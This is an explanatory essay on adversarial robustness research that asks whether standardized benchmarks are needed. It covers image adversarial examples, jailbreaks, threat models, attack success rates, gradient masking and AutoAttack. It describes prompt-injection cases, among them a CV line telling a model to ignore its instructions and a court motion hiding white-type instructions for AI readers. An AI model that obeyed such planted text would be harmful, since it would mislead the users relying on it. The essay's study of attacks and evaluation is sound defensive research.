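# Are standardized benchmarks necessary for cumulative progress in robustness research?

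## Attacks, defenses and two ways of testing them

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to work as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. The subject grew quickly after 2013, when researchers found that tiny changes to a picture could fool the best image classifiers of the day, and has since spread to language models. Some researchers propose defenses, which are changes to a model or the system around it meant to make attacks fail. Others, and sometimes the same people, try to break those defenses. Researchers have disagreed for most of that time about how to test a defense, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the attacks look like and what a test result can establish.

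### Three kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong output. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photograph of a tabby cat that a classifier labels correctly with 88 percent confidence. After a barely visible change to the pixels, the classifier labels the picture guacamole with 99 percent confidence.

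An attacker can find such a change using much the same method that trained the classifier. Training uses gradient descent, which computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that lowers it. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, shifting every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient at that pixel. They explain that such small shifts are enough mainly because their effects add up. If a model sums n inputs with weights whose average size is m, shifting each input by ε in the worst direction moves the sum by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, which is large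 in most images, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, built a harmless version of this problem in which the only forbidden content is the word "purple". When asked what red and blue make, one of their trained models answers that the result is a color between the two. The attacker then runs an automated search for characters that, when added to the question, make the reply start with "Purple".

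In a prompt injection attack, instructions hidden in data that a model reads divert it from its user's task. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of an employer who asks a model to summarize a candidate's strengths and weaknesses, where the candidate's CV contains a line telling the model to ignore its instructions and report that this candidate is the best fit. The user is the victim here, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak. Greshake (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described this indirect route and traced it to a blurred line between data and instructions, since the model receives both as text. In a real case from July 2026, Search Engine Journal reports, a plaintiff in Connecticut scattered three-point white type through a court motion, telling any AI model that processed the document to agree with it.

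### Threat models and scores

Whether an attack counts against a defense depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defense, because without one the claim "this model is robust" is either impossible to refute or trivially false. An attacker with no limits could change the model's answer by replacing a photograph of a cat with one of guacamole. A defender who has stated no limits could dismiss any successful attack as out of scope. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for the US standards institute NIST, similarly sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, according to the OECD's summary.

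Researchers usually classify attackers by what they know about the model. White-box attackers can see inside the model and compute its gradients, while black-box attackers see only its outputs, sometimes with confidence scores. A defense that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker with the same goals and limits, but a defense that withstands every black-box attacker may still fail against a white-box one.

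The standard score for classifiers is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs a classifier gets right under every perturbation the threat model allows. An image counts as wrong if the classifier fails on a single allowed perturbation, and even a small image has far more permitted variants than anyone could check. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly under the usual distance limits is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

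Work on language models mostly reports an attack success rate instead, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that a judge counts as successes. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. Whether attempts or goals are counted can greatly change the rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published result in which one jailbreak method had a success rate of 89 percent and another had 31 percent. The first method drew 392 replies for each goal and needed only one of them to succeed, while the second had a single reply. If each try has a 1 percent chance of success, 392 tries produce at least one success 98 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁹²), so the gap may reflect the counting more than the methods.

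### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack shows that the defense has a weakness. A failed attack may mean that no harmful input exists, or only that this attack did not find one. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that in computer security generally, observation can show that a system is insecure but cannot show that it is secure.

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack causes errors on 40 of those 90. Robust accuracy is then at most 50 percent. If another attack causes errors on 20 of the remaining 50, it is at most 30 percent. Further attacks can lower this figure but not raise it, so testing with attacks gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. This is also why *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends scoring each image against whichever attack works best on it, because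 two attacks that each leave 50 images correctly classified may together leave only 30. A measured attack success rate, by contrast, is a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve. This holds only if the judge is accurate, since a judge that counts harmless replies as successes can make the measured rate higher than the true one.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that an ordinary score on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of average performance, and more test data shrinks its error. A score against one particular attack is biased toward making the model look robust, and adding test images does not reduce that bias. The bias can be large enough to reverse a ranking. On a standard set of small images, a defense called PixelDefend had 75 percent robust accuracy under the kind of test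 its inventors had used, against 47 percent for adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs. Under stronger attacks, PixelDefend fell below 10 percent, while the upper bound on accuracy for adversarial training stayed at about 47 percent.

The purple task shows the same gap for language models. Kim and colleagues trained three models to resist attack strings, then tested them on new strings optimized against the original models. The defense blocked all of them. When they repeated the search against the newly trained models, the defense blocked between 0 and 8.7 percent. The training made the attack take more computation, with the search on one model needing 2,300 steps instead of 500, but it didn't remove the weakness.

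Mathematical proofs can establish a lower bound on robust accuracy. But as Carlini and colleagues explained in 2019, such proofs cover only the specific inputs examined and usually require a network designed to make them possible. Most claims of robustness therefore rest on failed attacks, and how convincing they are depends on how good those attacks were.

### A common procedure or an informed attacker

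Machine learning researchers usually compare methods by testing them all the same way. A benchmark here means a shared task, threat model, metric and test procedure for comparing methods. The simplest robustness benchmark uses a fixed attack, which testers apply unchanged to every defense.

For image classifiers there was a technical case for this. Gradient descent is close to a universal attack because, as a rule of thumb from Carlini's talk puts it, anyone who can train a model can attack it. Language models are harder to attack this way because text comes in discrete units that an attacker cannot change by a small amount, and nobody has a formula that determines exactly whether a reply contains instructions for a bomb. Carlini claimed to be able to judge an image defense in two days, but at the time of the talk doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model.

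Computer security starts from a different assumption. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs required that a military cipher stay secure even if everything about it except the key fell into enemy hands. An army can replace a key in minutes, but not the whole design of a cipher. Applying Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning means assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works. The defense can still keep some secrets, but Carlini and colleagues ask that they be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each input qualifies, but a fixed vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

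This assumption calls for testing with an adaptive attack, one designed or adjusted to defeat a particular defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* specifies that the defender finishes the defense first, and then the attacker, who knows the defense and is limited only by the threat model, tries to defeat it. If the defender changes anything afterwards, the attacker can try again.

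Adaptive attacks make defenses harder to compare. If two defenses have 20 and 40 percent robust accuracy after separate adaptive attacks, the defenses may differ in strength, or one attacker may have worked harder. Using the same fixed attack on both removes that ambiguity, but leaves unknown how much each result overestimates the defense's true robust accuracy.

### Three readings of "necessary"

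The claim that robustness research needs standardized benchmarks can mean at least three things, and different evidence bears on each.

On the strictest reading, the claim that standardized benchmarks are necessary means that cumulative progress is impossible without them. A single good counterexample would refute this, and a rival account of how knowledge grows predicts such counterexamples. *Guarantees in Security* (2024), drawing on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, proposes that security claims improve through refutation. Someone finds a case that breaks a claim, and researchers refine the claim in response. The work on gradient masking seems to be an example. A defense masks gradients when it hides from the attacker which way to push the input, without removing the inputs that cause errors. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues and *Obfuscated Gradients* attacked published defenses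 without a leaderboard to guide them, and reached similar conclusions about how many relied on gradient masking. Uesato and colleagues did use standard datasets and make the test conditions comparable, so the episode counts more against the need for a fixed attack than against the need for anything shared.

Herley's argument also implies that if "progress" means systems that are in fact secure, nobody can observe it, so no evidence could refute the claim that benchmarks are necessary for it. The claim is testable if progress means something observable, such as results that later researchers can check, compare and build on.

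A more modest version of the claim is that a field may still learn things without benchmarks, but nobody can compare its results. Much of the practical case for benchmarks depends on this version. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two attack success rates can be compared if both estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and both measure them validly. Meeting those conditions requires explicit and compatible definitions, but whether it also requires one fixed attack is a separate question.

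The weakest reading of the claim that benchmarks are necessary is that they provide a useful minimum test, which catches bad defenses early. Carlini and colleagues say something close to this when they call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient", though they add that testing against such attacks is of very limited use. Their "necessary" applies to individual defenses and doesn't imply that the research field needs standardized benchmarks.

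On any of these readings, a good score does not show that a system is secure, because a score on any benchmark is only an upper bound on robustness. A critic who breaks a high-scoring defense has therefore refuted a claim about that defense, but has not yet shown that the field could do without the benchmark.

Among the advocates, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that meaningful progress on language models requires such objectives. They report that Rando and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar diagnosis of the field's difficulties. Croce and colleagues run a standardized leaderboard for image classifiers. Among the critics, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, want defenses tested against strong adaptive attackers, and accept that their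 own figures are not necessarily comparable across defenses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen defenses to see whether their original tests had been adequate, and said it did not mean to call the underlying techniques worthless. The camps overlap a good deal. Croce and colleagues invite adaptive attacks on the models they list, and Schwinn and colleagues call such attacks crucial. The camps still disagree about which parts of a test should stay the same from one defense to the next.

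## A common threat model and a common metric

Suppose one paper reports 60 percent robust accuracy for a classifier when the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4 steps out of 255, and another reports 50 percent for a different classifier when the attacker may change each value by up to 8. The second attacker can make every change the first can, plus larger ones, so the second classifier may well be the more robust one. The two numbers aren't enough to tell, and anyone who wants to build on the better method must first rerun one test under the other's conditions. This is the basic argument for fixing the threat model and the metric, since results accumulate only if they measure the same thing. The argument does not depend on fixing the attack as well, and some of the strongest critics of fixed attacks accept it.

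### The perturbation set for images

Image researchers fixed the question by agreeing on a perturbation set, usually written Δ, which contains every change the attacker may make to an image. Croce and colleagues build their definition of robust accuracy on it. Write f(x) for the class that a classifier predicts for an image x, and y for the correct class. A change δ is a successful attack if it belongs to Δ and f(x + δ) differs from y. Let c(x, y) equal 1 when f(x) = y and 0 otherwise. Over n test images,

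robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ min { c(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) : δ ∈ Δ }.

Taking the minimum applies the worst-case rule, so a single bad version counts in full, however unlikely it is to arise by chance. Croce and colleagues also test classifiers on ordinary image corruptions, where nobody is trying to cause an error. For these, they average over the types of corruption.

The most widely studied perturbation set limits the largest change to any single value in the image (the ℓ∞ distance). On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel color photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255. Computers store each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue, and classifiers usually receive these numbers divided by 255. The attacker can therefore raise or lower each stored number by at most 8, about 3 percent of its range, so a red value of 120 can become anything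 from 112 to 128. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 such numbers, so even an attacker restricted to whole numbers can choose from up to 17³⁰⁷² versions of the image.

Another common set limits the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each color value. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Under this rule, an attacker can change one color value by half its range, which the 8/255 rule forbids. Under the 8/255 rule, an attacker can change all 3,072 values by 8 steps, which gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.7 and exceeds the ℓ2 limit. Neither set contains the other, and a score under one doesn't limit what the score under the other can be.

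Croce and colleagues took their limits from earlier work, which set them low enough that the true label should stay the same. A program can therefore score the test without a person looking at each altered picture. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) mostly criticizes the convention, but grants that the number of papers using it shows how much quantifiable rules help follow-up research.

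Agreed rules also let readers catch mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues noticed papers that report more robustness against a strictly stronger attacker than against a weaker one, such as a higher score against white-box attacks than black-box ones. The stronger attacker can always imitate the weaker one, so such a result means that the test missed attacks.

A threat model and metric that everyone shares can still be poorly chosen. DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, tested many attacks against many defenses under common conditions. As Croce and colleagues recount, Carlini objected that it averaged over attacks instead of taking the worst case, tested defenses under threat models they had not been trained for, and allowed excessively large changes to the images. A large enough change can alter what the picture shows, so an answer scored as an error may be correct.

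### What language-model researchers have not fixed

Research on language models has nothing as definite as Δ, and Schwinn and colleagues call its definitions of robustness vague. Part of the difficulty is that a language model writes free text, which may differ each time it receives the same prompt, whereas a classifier returns one label that is right or wrong. A full comparison of language models therefore has to cover the distribution of possible replies. Developers also train their models toward different aims. Some benchmarks count copyright compliance as a security property, so if one developer trained a model to refuse requests for song lyrics and another did not, a gap between their scores would partly reflect their policies.

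*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why nobody has found a counterpart to the perturbation set. Schwinn and colleagues had cited the paper as an independent version of their diagnosis, before it appeared at a 2026 conference under its current title. With images, the right answer depends on the input, so researchers had to limit how much an attack could change the picture, and a limit on distance was a natural choice. With jailbreaks, the reply is forbidden whatever the prompt, so there is no starting point from which to measure distance, and any text is a legitimate attack.

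Allowing the attacker to use "any text at all" is too loose, because a prompt that supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it may well succeed without revealing anything new about the model. Rando and colleagues see no universal standard for which prompts should count. Some threat models also let the attacker retrain the model. This would be pointless for a classifier, since the attacker could simply train it to be inaccurate, but an attacker who wants dangerous information from a language model doesn't mind if the model gets worse at everything else.

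Searching for the worst case is also harder without a clear objective. Automated attacks outperformed people on image classifiers, but both papers report that human jailbreakers outperformed automated methods on language models, though the evidence they cite for this dates from 2024. Schwinn and colleagues add that automated attacks typically succeeded on well under 100 percent of goals even against undefended models, so a low success rate against a defended model may have little to do with the defense.

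Schwinn and colleagues propose narrower datasets, proxy goals that a test can measure reliably, and work on one type of harm at a time. Studying one harm at a time would remove the song-lyrics problem, provided that every model in the comparison was meant to refuse requests involving that harm. The purple task that Kim and colleagues built is one such proxy goal, because a program can check for a word without judging what is harmful.

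Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, both known for breaking published defenses with adaptive attacks, also call for well-defined problems in a paper with Rando and others. They distinguish two reasons for doing this research. One is to find security holes in real systems, where an attack on a vaguely defined problem can be valuable if the potential harm is clear. The other is to advance scientific understanding, for which they recommend formal, well-defined sub-problems, modeled on the distance limits used for images. They write that if researchers cannot make progress on those, there is "little hope of addressing the broader, fuzzier challenges" of securing language models.

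So people with a strong security background endorse common definitions for one of the two purposes, without endorsing fixed attacks for either. They also point out that robustness under the distance limits remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. The clear definition still let researchers measure how far they were from a solution, which they cannot yet do for jailbreaks.

Prompt injection shows that agreeing on a metric and agreeing on a threat model are separate problems. The attacker's goal is often concrete, such as making an assistant send an email, so a test can check whether the assistant sent it. But the attacker may write anything, anywhere the assistant will read it, and may steer the assistant gradually over many steps. Rando and colleagues conclude that it is inherently difficult to create a standardized toy problem for prompt injection.

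### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues draw on measurement theory, the branch of social science concerned with whether a number measures what it is supposed to. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, just as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates the rate in a wider population of patients. Comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one would be misleading, however many patients took part, because the two figures estimate different things.

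The underlying probability that a jailbreak succeeds depends on the criteria for counting a reply as a violation and the distribution of harmful goals the test is meant to represent. It also depends on the attack method, the attacker's resources and knowledge, the model's settings, and how the tester combines repeated tries into one verdict per goal. Two success rates can support a claim that one system is safer than another only if all of these match, or differ in ways that don't affect the claim.

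The effect of repeated tries on the attack success rate depends on how the chance of success varies across prompts. Suppose two systems each give a harmful reply to 5 percent of prompts on a single try. In system A, every try on every prompt has an independent 5 percent chance of success. In system B, 5 percent of prompts always succeed and the rest never do. After 50 tries per prompt, the attacker has succeeded at least once on about 92 percent of prompts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) for system A, but still on only 5 percent for system B.

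If an attack on a prompt succeeds with probability p on one try, it succeeds at least once in K tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, and the test's overall success rate is the average of this probability over all prompts. The probability rises steeply for small p and then flattens, so for a given single-try rate, the average is highest when all prompts are equally vulnerable and lowest when each prompt either always or never succeeds. If we know only that a system fails 5 percent of the time on one try, its 50-try failure rate could therefore be anywhere between 5 and 92 percent.

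Allowing more tries can also reverse a ranking. If an attacker's chance of success against system A were 4 percent per try, A would look safer than system B on a single try, but after 50 tries the attacker would have succeeded on about 87 percent of prompts against A and 5 percent against B. Which comparison matters depends on whether a real attacker can keep trying. A service that bans users after one bad request is closer to the single-try case, while a model that people can download and run at home is closer to the 50-try case.

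Something like this happens in real models. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models, 49 times under each of many settings. As they raised the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, the single-try success rate stayed at about 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries kept rising. Higher temperatures made many prompts less likely to succeed on any one try, but raised others from practically no chance to a small one, which can be enough for at least one success in 49 tries.

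They then reconsidered a large published evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods, which gave each method about 50 tries per goal but sent the plain request only once as a baseline. When they sent each plain request 50 times to one of the models at high temperature, 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88 percent on that model, and most of the others had scored below 60. The judges were not identical, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the methods' apparent success may have come from repeated tries.

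The same evaluation also had a problem with its distribution of goals. Its 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found one whose answer would clearly violate the developer's policy, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly harmless. Giving every model the same list would not fix this, because the comparison would still not measure safety. They argue that standardizing the setup is not enough, both for this reason and because a judge may make more errors on one model's replies than on another's.

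Under their framework, the attack method is one of the conditions, so when each defense is tested with its own adaptive attack, the success rates estimate different quantities. Testers can avoid this by defining the quantity as the success rate of the best attack that anyone could find within a stated budget. That definition is coherent and close to what a defender wants to know, but each test gives only a lower bound on that rate, and testers still have to choose a unit for the budget.

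### Success as a function of the attacker's compute

The number of tries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort, because one try can take far more computation than another. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead measures effort in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The idea comes from cryptography, where analysts rate a system by its work factor, the amount of computation needed to break it. Running a text of L tokens through a model with N parameters takes about 2NL operations. The total for one attack step is the sum of these runs through the target model, the judge and any model that helps write the attack, plus the operations needed to compute gradients if the attack uses them.

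A risk-compute curve plots the share of goals achieved against the average computation spent per goal as the attacker's allowance grows from one step to ten. One number read off this curve is the computation at which an attack first succeeds on half the goals.

They ran three attacks on ten models. The one that needs the least compute wraps the request in a randomly chosen disguise, such as a role-play or a simple encoding. In another, a second language model rewrites the prompt after each refusal. The one that needs the most compute uses gradients to build a string of characters that it appends to the request, testing 128 candidates at every step. Against a version of the model Tulu 3 that had not yet had any safety training, all three attacks succeeded on every goal within ten steps, but to reach half the goals, the gradient attack needed about 59 trillion operations and the disguise attack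 about 9 trillion.

Under the prompt-rewriting attack, a small Qwen3 model was more robust than a version of it with extra safety training when the attacker had little compute, but less robust when the attacker had more. If a benchmark reported success at only one budget, the models' ranking would depend on which budget its designers chose. Under the gradient attack, the safety-trained version was less robust at every budget. Within ten steps, the attack reached 67 percent of goals against that version and 36 percent against the original.

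Some of the results need careful reading because the reported computation includes running the target model. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that the gradient attack needed 20 times more computation to reach half the goals on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model than on a version about 15 times smaller. But almost all of the attack's computation is spent running the target, so the larger model would require about 15 times more even if the attack took the same number of steps. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from size alone. The larger model did resist somewhat better, since the attack's success rate within ten steps fell from 99 to 73 percent. When an attacker sends prompts to a commercial service, the company pays for running the target.

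Operation counts also leave out human effort and the possibility that one person works out an attack and thousands copy it. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not try adaptive attacks, which they expect would lower the measured robustness. The curves add the attacker's budget to a common metric as a stated condition of the test, so that results at different budgets don't get mixed up.

### Toy problems and real threats

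Papers on adversarial examples have often motivated the subject with a stop sign subtly altered to fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any lighting. Signs already blow over in the wind, so the cars' designers have to handle missing signs anyway.

Gilmer and colleagues object to the standard rules in general. In more than fifty papers, the attacker receives a random image and may alter it only within a small distance. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and could not find a compelling one. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop or re-film the picture to get past automated filters, and their viewers tolerate the result. Spammers compose images from scratch. The distance limits are also a poor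 measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but for most images it counts as a large change by any of the usual measures.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the point on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The best defense at the time, from Madry and colleagues, had withstood many attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.3. Changing only background pixels, without regard to that limit, left the digits fully readable but reduced the defense's accuracy to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle caused an error after a median of six attempts, without access to the model's parameters.

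An even simpler attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defenses raise the ordinary error rate, which helps this attacker. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, dissents on this point in the paper itself. He thinks that errors an attacker can easily find and repeat at will matter more than ordinary ones, and that the right balance depends on how often attackers appear. A defense that lowers ordinary accuracy by 5 points and raises accuracy under attack by 45 points improves overall accuracy only if attackers supply more than a tenth of the inputs. The paper reproduces a calculation that puts this threshold at 7.1 percent for one actual defense.

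Gilmer and colleagues still wanted shared metrics, but they asked for a broader set that better reflected what real attackers do. They suggested testing defenses on families of harmless-looking changes not used in training. They conceded that this is hard because no formula determines whether a change preserves what a picture shows.

Defenders of the standard rules answer that solving the simple case is necessary, and both Croce and colleagues and Rando and colleagues describe robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient. This holds if the simple problem is part of the real one. An attacker who may make any change that preserves the content can make small changes that leave the label intact, so a classifier that fails against small changes cannot be robust against everything that attacker might do. That doesn't mean a system containing the classifier is insecure. A device that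 announces every voice command it receives, to use one of Gilmer and colleagues' examples, gives its owner some protection even if the speech recognizer is easy to fool.

A higher score on the simple problem also doesn't necessarily bring anyone closer to solving the real one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had hoped that solutions to the small-change problem would generalize. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best methods amounted to training directly on the metric and seemed not to carry over to other threat models. Croce and colleagues later cited work that found some benefits elsewhere, including robustness to kinds of change not used in training, so the evidence is mixed. The necessary-condition argument supports using the simple problem to reject defenses that fail it, but using it to measure progress toward real security requires separate evidence that the gains transfer.

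Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap between simplified objectives and reality as an objection to their own proposals. They also acknowledge that narrow problems may leave researchers unprepared for unforeseen threats, and that models may gain new capabilities too quickly for careful work on small problems to keep up. The last two objections seem to count against studying only small problems. Rando and colleagues leave room for open-ended attacks on real systems alongside the formal work, which partly addresses the objection about unforeseen threats but not the one about how quickly models gain capabilities.

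The necessary-condition argument also fits some of the proposed simplifications better than others. Studying one type of harm isolates part of the real problem, and so does limiting jailbreaks to a prefix of fixed length, a restriction that Rando and colleagues mention. A defense that fails on such a part has also failed on the whole problem. But a proxy goal, such as preventing the word "purple", isn't part of preventing instructions for a bomb. A defense that relied on recognizing dangerous chemistry, for instance, could in principle fail at the first and succeed at the second. A failure on a proxy therefore counts against a defense only once someone has shown that the defense works the same way on both tasks.

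## A fixed attack as a minimum test

Two researchers can agree on the threat model and the metric and still get very different scores for the same classifier, because the score also depends on how well each one attacks it. When the designers of a defense run the attack themselves, a badly chosen attack makes their defense look stronger than it is. Advocates of a fixed attack want to remove that choice by running one well-built attack, with the same settings, on every defense.

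### How designers' own tests go wrong

Most tests of image classifiers use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many gradient steps and, after each one, resets any pixel value that has changed by more than the limit back to that limit. The tester chooses the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the number of random restarts. If the limit is 8/255, 40 steps of 0.1/255 can move a value by at most 4/255, so at least half of the allowed change goes unused. With steps of 16/255, a value at one end of the allowed range jumps straight to the other end and can't settle anywhere in between. A paper could truthfully describe either test as 40 steps of the standard attack.

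In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defenses accepted at one machine learning conference in 2018, all of which supposedly withstood white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking caused by the defense's design. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. They could not lower the robustness reported for the other two, which both used adversarial training.

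Some of the original tests had visible problems. One defense switched off random parts of the network each time it ran, and its designers tested it with an attack that took a single gradient step. An attack that took many steps, averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each, reduced its accuracy to zero. Another defense converted each color value into a coarse code and, combined with adversarial training, kept 80 percent accuracy in its designers' white-box test. Their own black-box test reduced accuracy further, to 67 percent, a sign that the white-box attack was not working properly. A better white-box attack reduced it to 30 percent, well below what adversarial training achieves alone.

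Designers then began to test more carefully. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr and three co-authors report that designers tested almost none of their defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr's team still reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defenses it examined, using only well-known techniques.

Tramèr and his co-authors found mostly ordinary mistakes. Xiao and colleagues had proposed a network that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes its output jump around when the input changes slightly. They ran attacks of 20 to 40 steps without restarts and reported 50.0 percent robust accuracy for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and his co-authors reduced it to 0.16 percent. Another group combined a classifier with one detector per class, and an attack had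 to fool only the detector for its target class. The group's own attack tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes, which wasted much of the perturbation it was allowed. Fixing this reduced robust accuracy from 30 to 11 percent, although Tramèr and his co-authors had initially expected this defense to hold.

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini demonstrates an even simpler case, involving a defense from a leading security conference. The defended classifier was 92 percent accurate on ordinary images, and when Carlini ran the designers' own attack, its accuracy on the tested images rose to 100 percent. Changing one character in the code, so that the attack followed the gradient in the opposite direction, reduced accuracy to 5 percent.

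None of this requires bad faith. Twelve of the thirteen groups replied to Tramèr and his co-authors and confirmed that the new results were accurate. But designers hope the attack on their defense will fail, so when it does, they have less reason to look for a bug in it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines Carlini and others published in 2019 could overestimate robustness. Croce and Hein blamed the lack of a test that works without tuning for each new defense, and built one called AutoAttack.

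### Four attacks in order

AutoAttack begins with a version of PGD that sets its own step size. Under a limit of 8/255, it starts with steps of 16/255 to explore widely. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22 and 41, then at shorter intervals. It halves the step size and continues from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if it has found no better point since that check and did not shorten its steps then.

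This first attack uses the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The attack can fail when the classifier's scores are far apart. Suppose a classifier gives three classes scores of 5, 2 and 1, and the first is correct. The usual formula converts these scores to a probability of about 94 percent for the correct class. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the classifier's answers, so it is exactly as easy to fool as before, but the probability of the second class falls to about 10⁻¹³⁰. That is too small for the number format that most neural networks use, so the computer rounds it to zero. The gradient then becomes zero too, and the attacker has no direction to follow.

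The second attack repeats the search with a loss that scaling can't affect. In its basic form, the loss is

−(score of the correct class − highest score of a wrong class) / (highest score − third-highest score).

For the classifier above, this is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = −0.75, and multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it. The loss becomes positive when the classifier gets the image wrong. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong class at a time, and tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. One of the defenses that Croce and Hein tested kept 89.48 percent robust accuracy against the first attack and none against the second.

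The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, and succeeds if that change is within the limit. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box search that makes random changes and keeps those that help, querying the classifier up to 5,000 times per image. It uses no gradients, so hiding them doesn't stop it.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as lost once any attack breaks it, so this gives the same score as running all four on every image and takes less time. AutoAttack is a fixed procedure rather than a fixed set of altered images. It computes new changes for each classifier, usually from that classifier's gradients, so it can exploit weaknesses peculiar to that classifier if one of the four attacks finds them.

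### How far published figures fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, which always give the same answer to the same image. In 48 cases, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure. It fell by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in 8. The largest drop was on handwritten digits, where one model went from 64.25 percent to zero. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the figure its designers had obtained with an attack that used much more computation and was restarted 180 times.

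The errors differed enough between models to change their ranking. For models that classify small color photographs, Zhang and Xu had reported 68.7 percent accuracy under attack, Carmon and colleagues 62.5 percent, and Madry and colleagues, who introduced the standard form of adversarial training, about 47 percent. Under AutoAttack, Zhang and Xu's model fell to 36.5 percent, Carmon and colleagues' to 59.5 percent, and Madry and colleagues' to 44.0 percent. A researcher who chose the model with the highest published figure would therefore have built on the weakest of the three.

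This is good evidence that a common attack, run the same way on every defense, would have been more accurate than the tests designers chose for themselves. It doesn't show how well AutoAttack would expose weaknesses in later defenses, because their designers could tune them to the attack, which didn't exist when the earlier defenses were built. The sample also leaves out defenses whose designers did not reply or could not supply a model.

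Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense", not as the strongest possible attack. Tramèr and his co-authors likewise call tests against existing attacks a useful sanity check, but they add an informal "no-free-lunch-theorem", which holds that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack was run on four of the thirteen defenses they attacked, and on two of those it succeeded only partly where their own attacks succeeded completely. Both groups therefore agree that failing a fixed attack counts against a defense and that passing one isn't enough. They disagree about how much a fixed attack can contribute to an evaluation. Tramèr and his co-authors urge designers to concentrate entirely on adaptive attacks and put the other results in an appendix, while Croce and Hein think a test that needs no expertise is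 what has been missing.

### Pooling by the worst case

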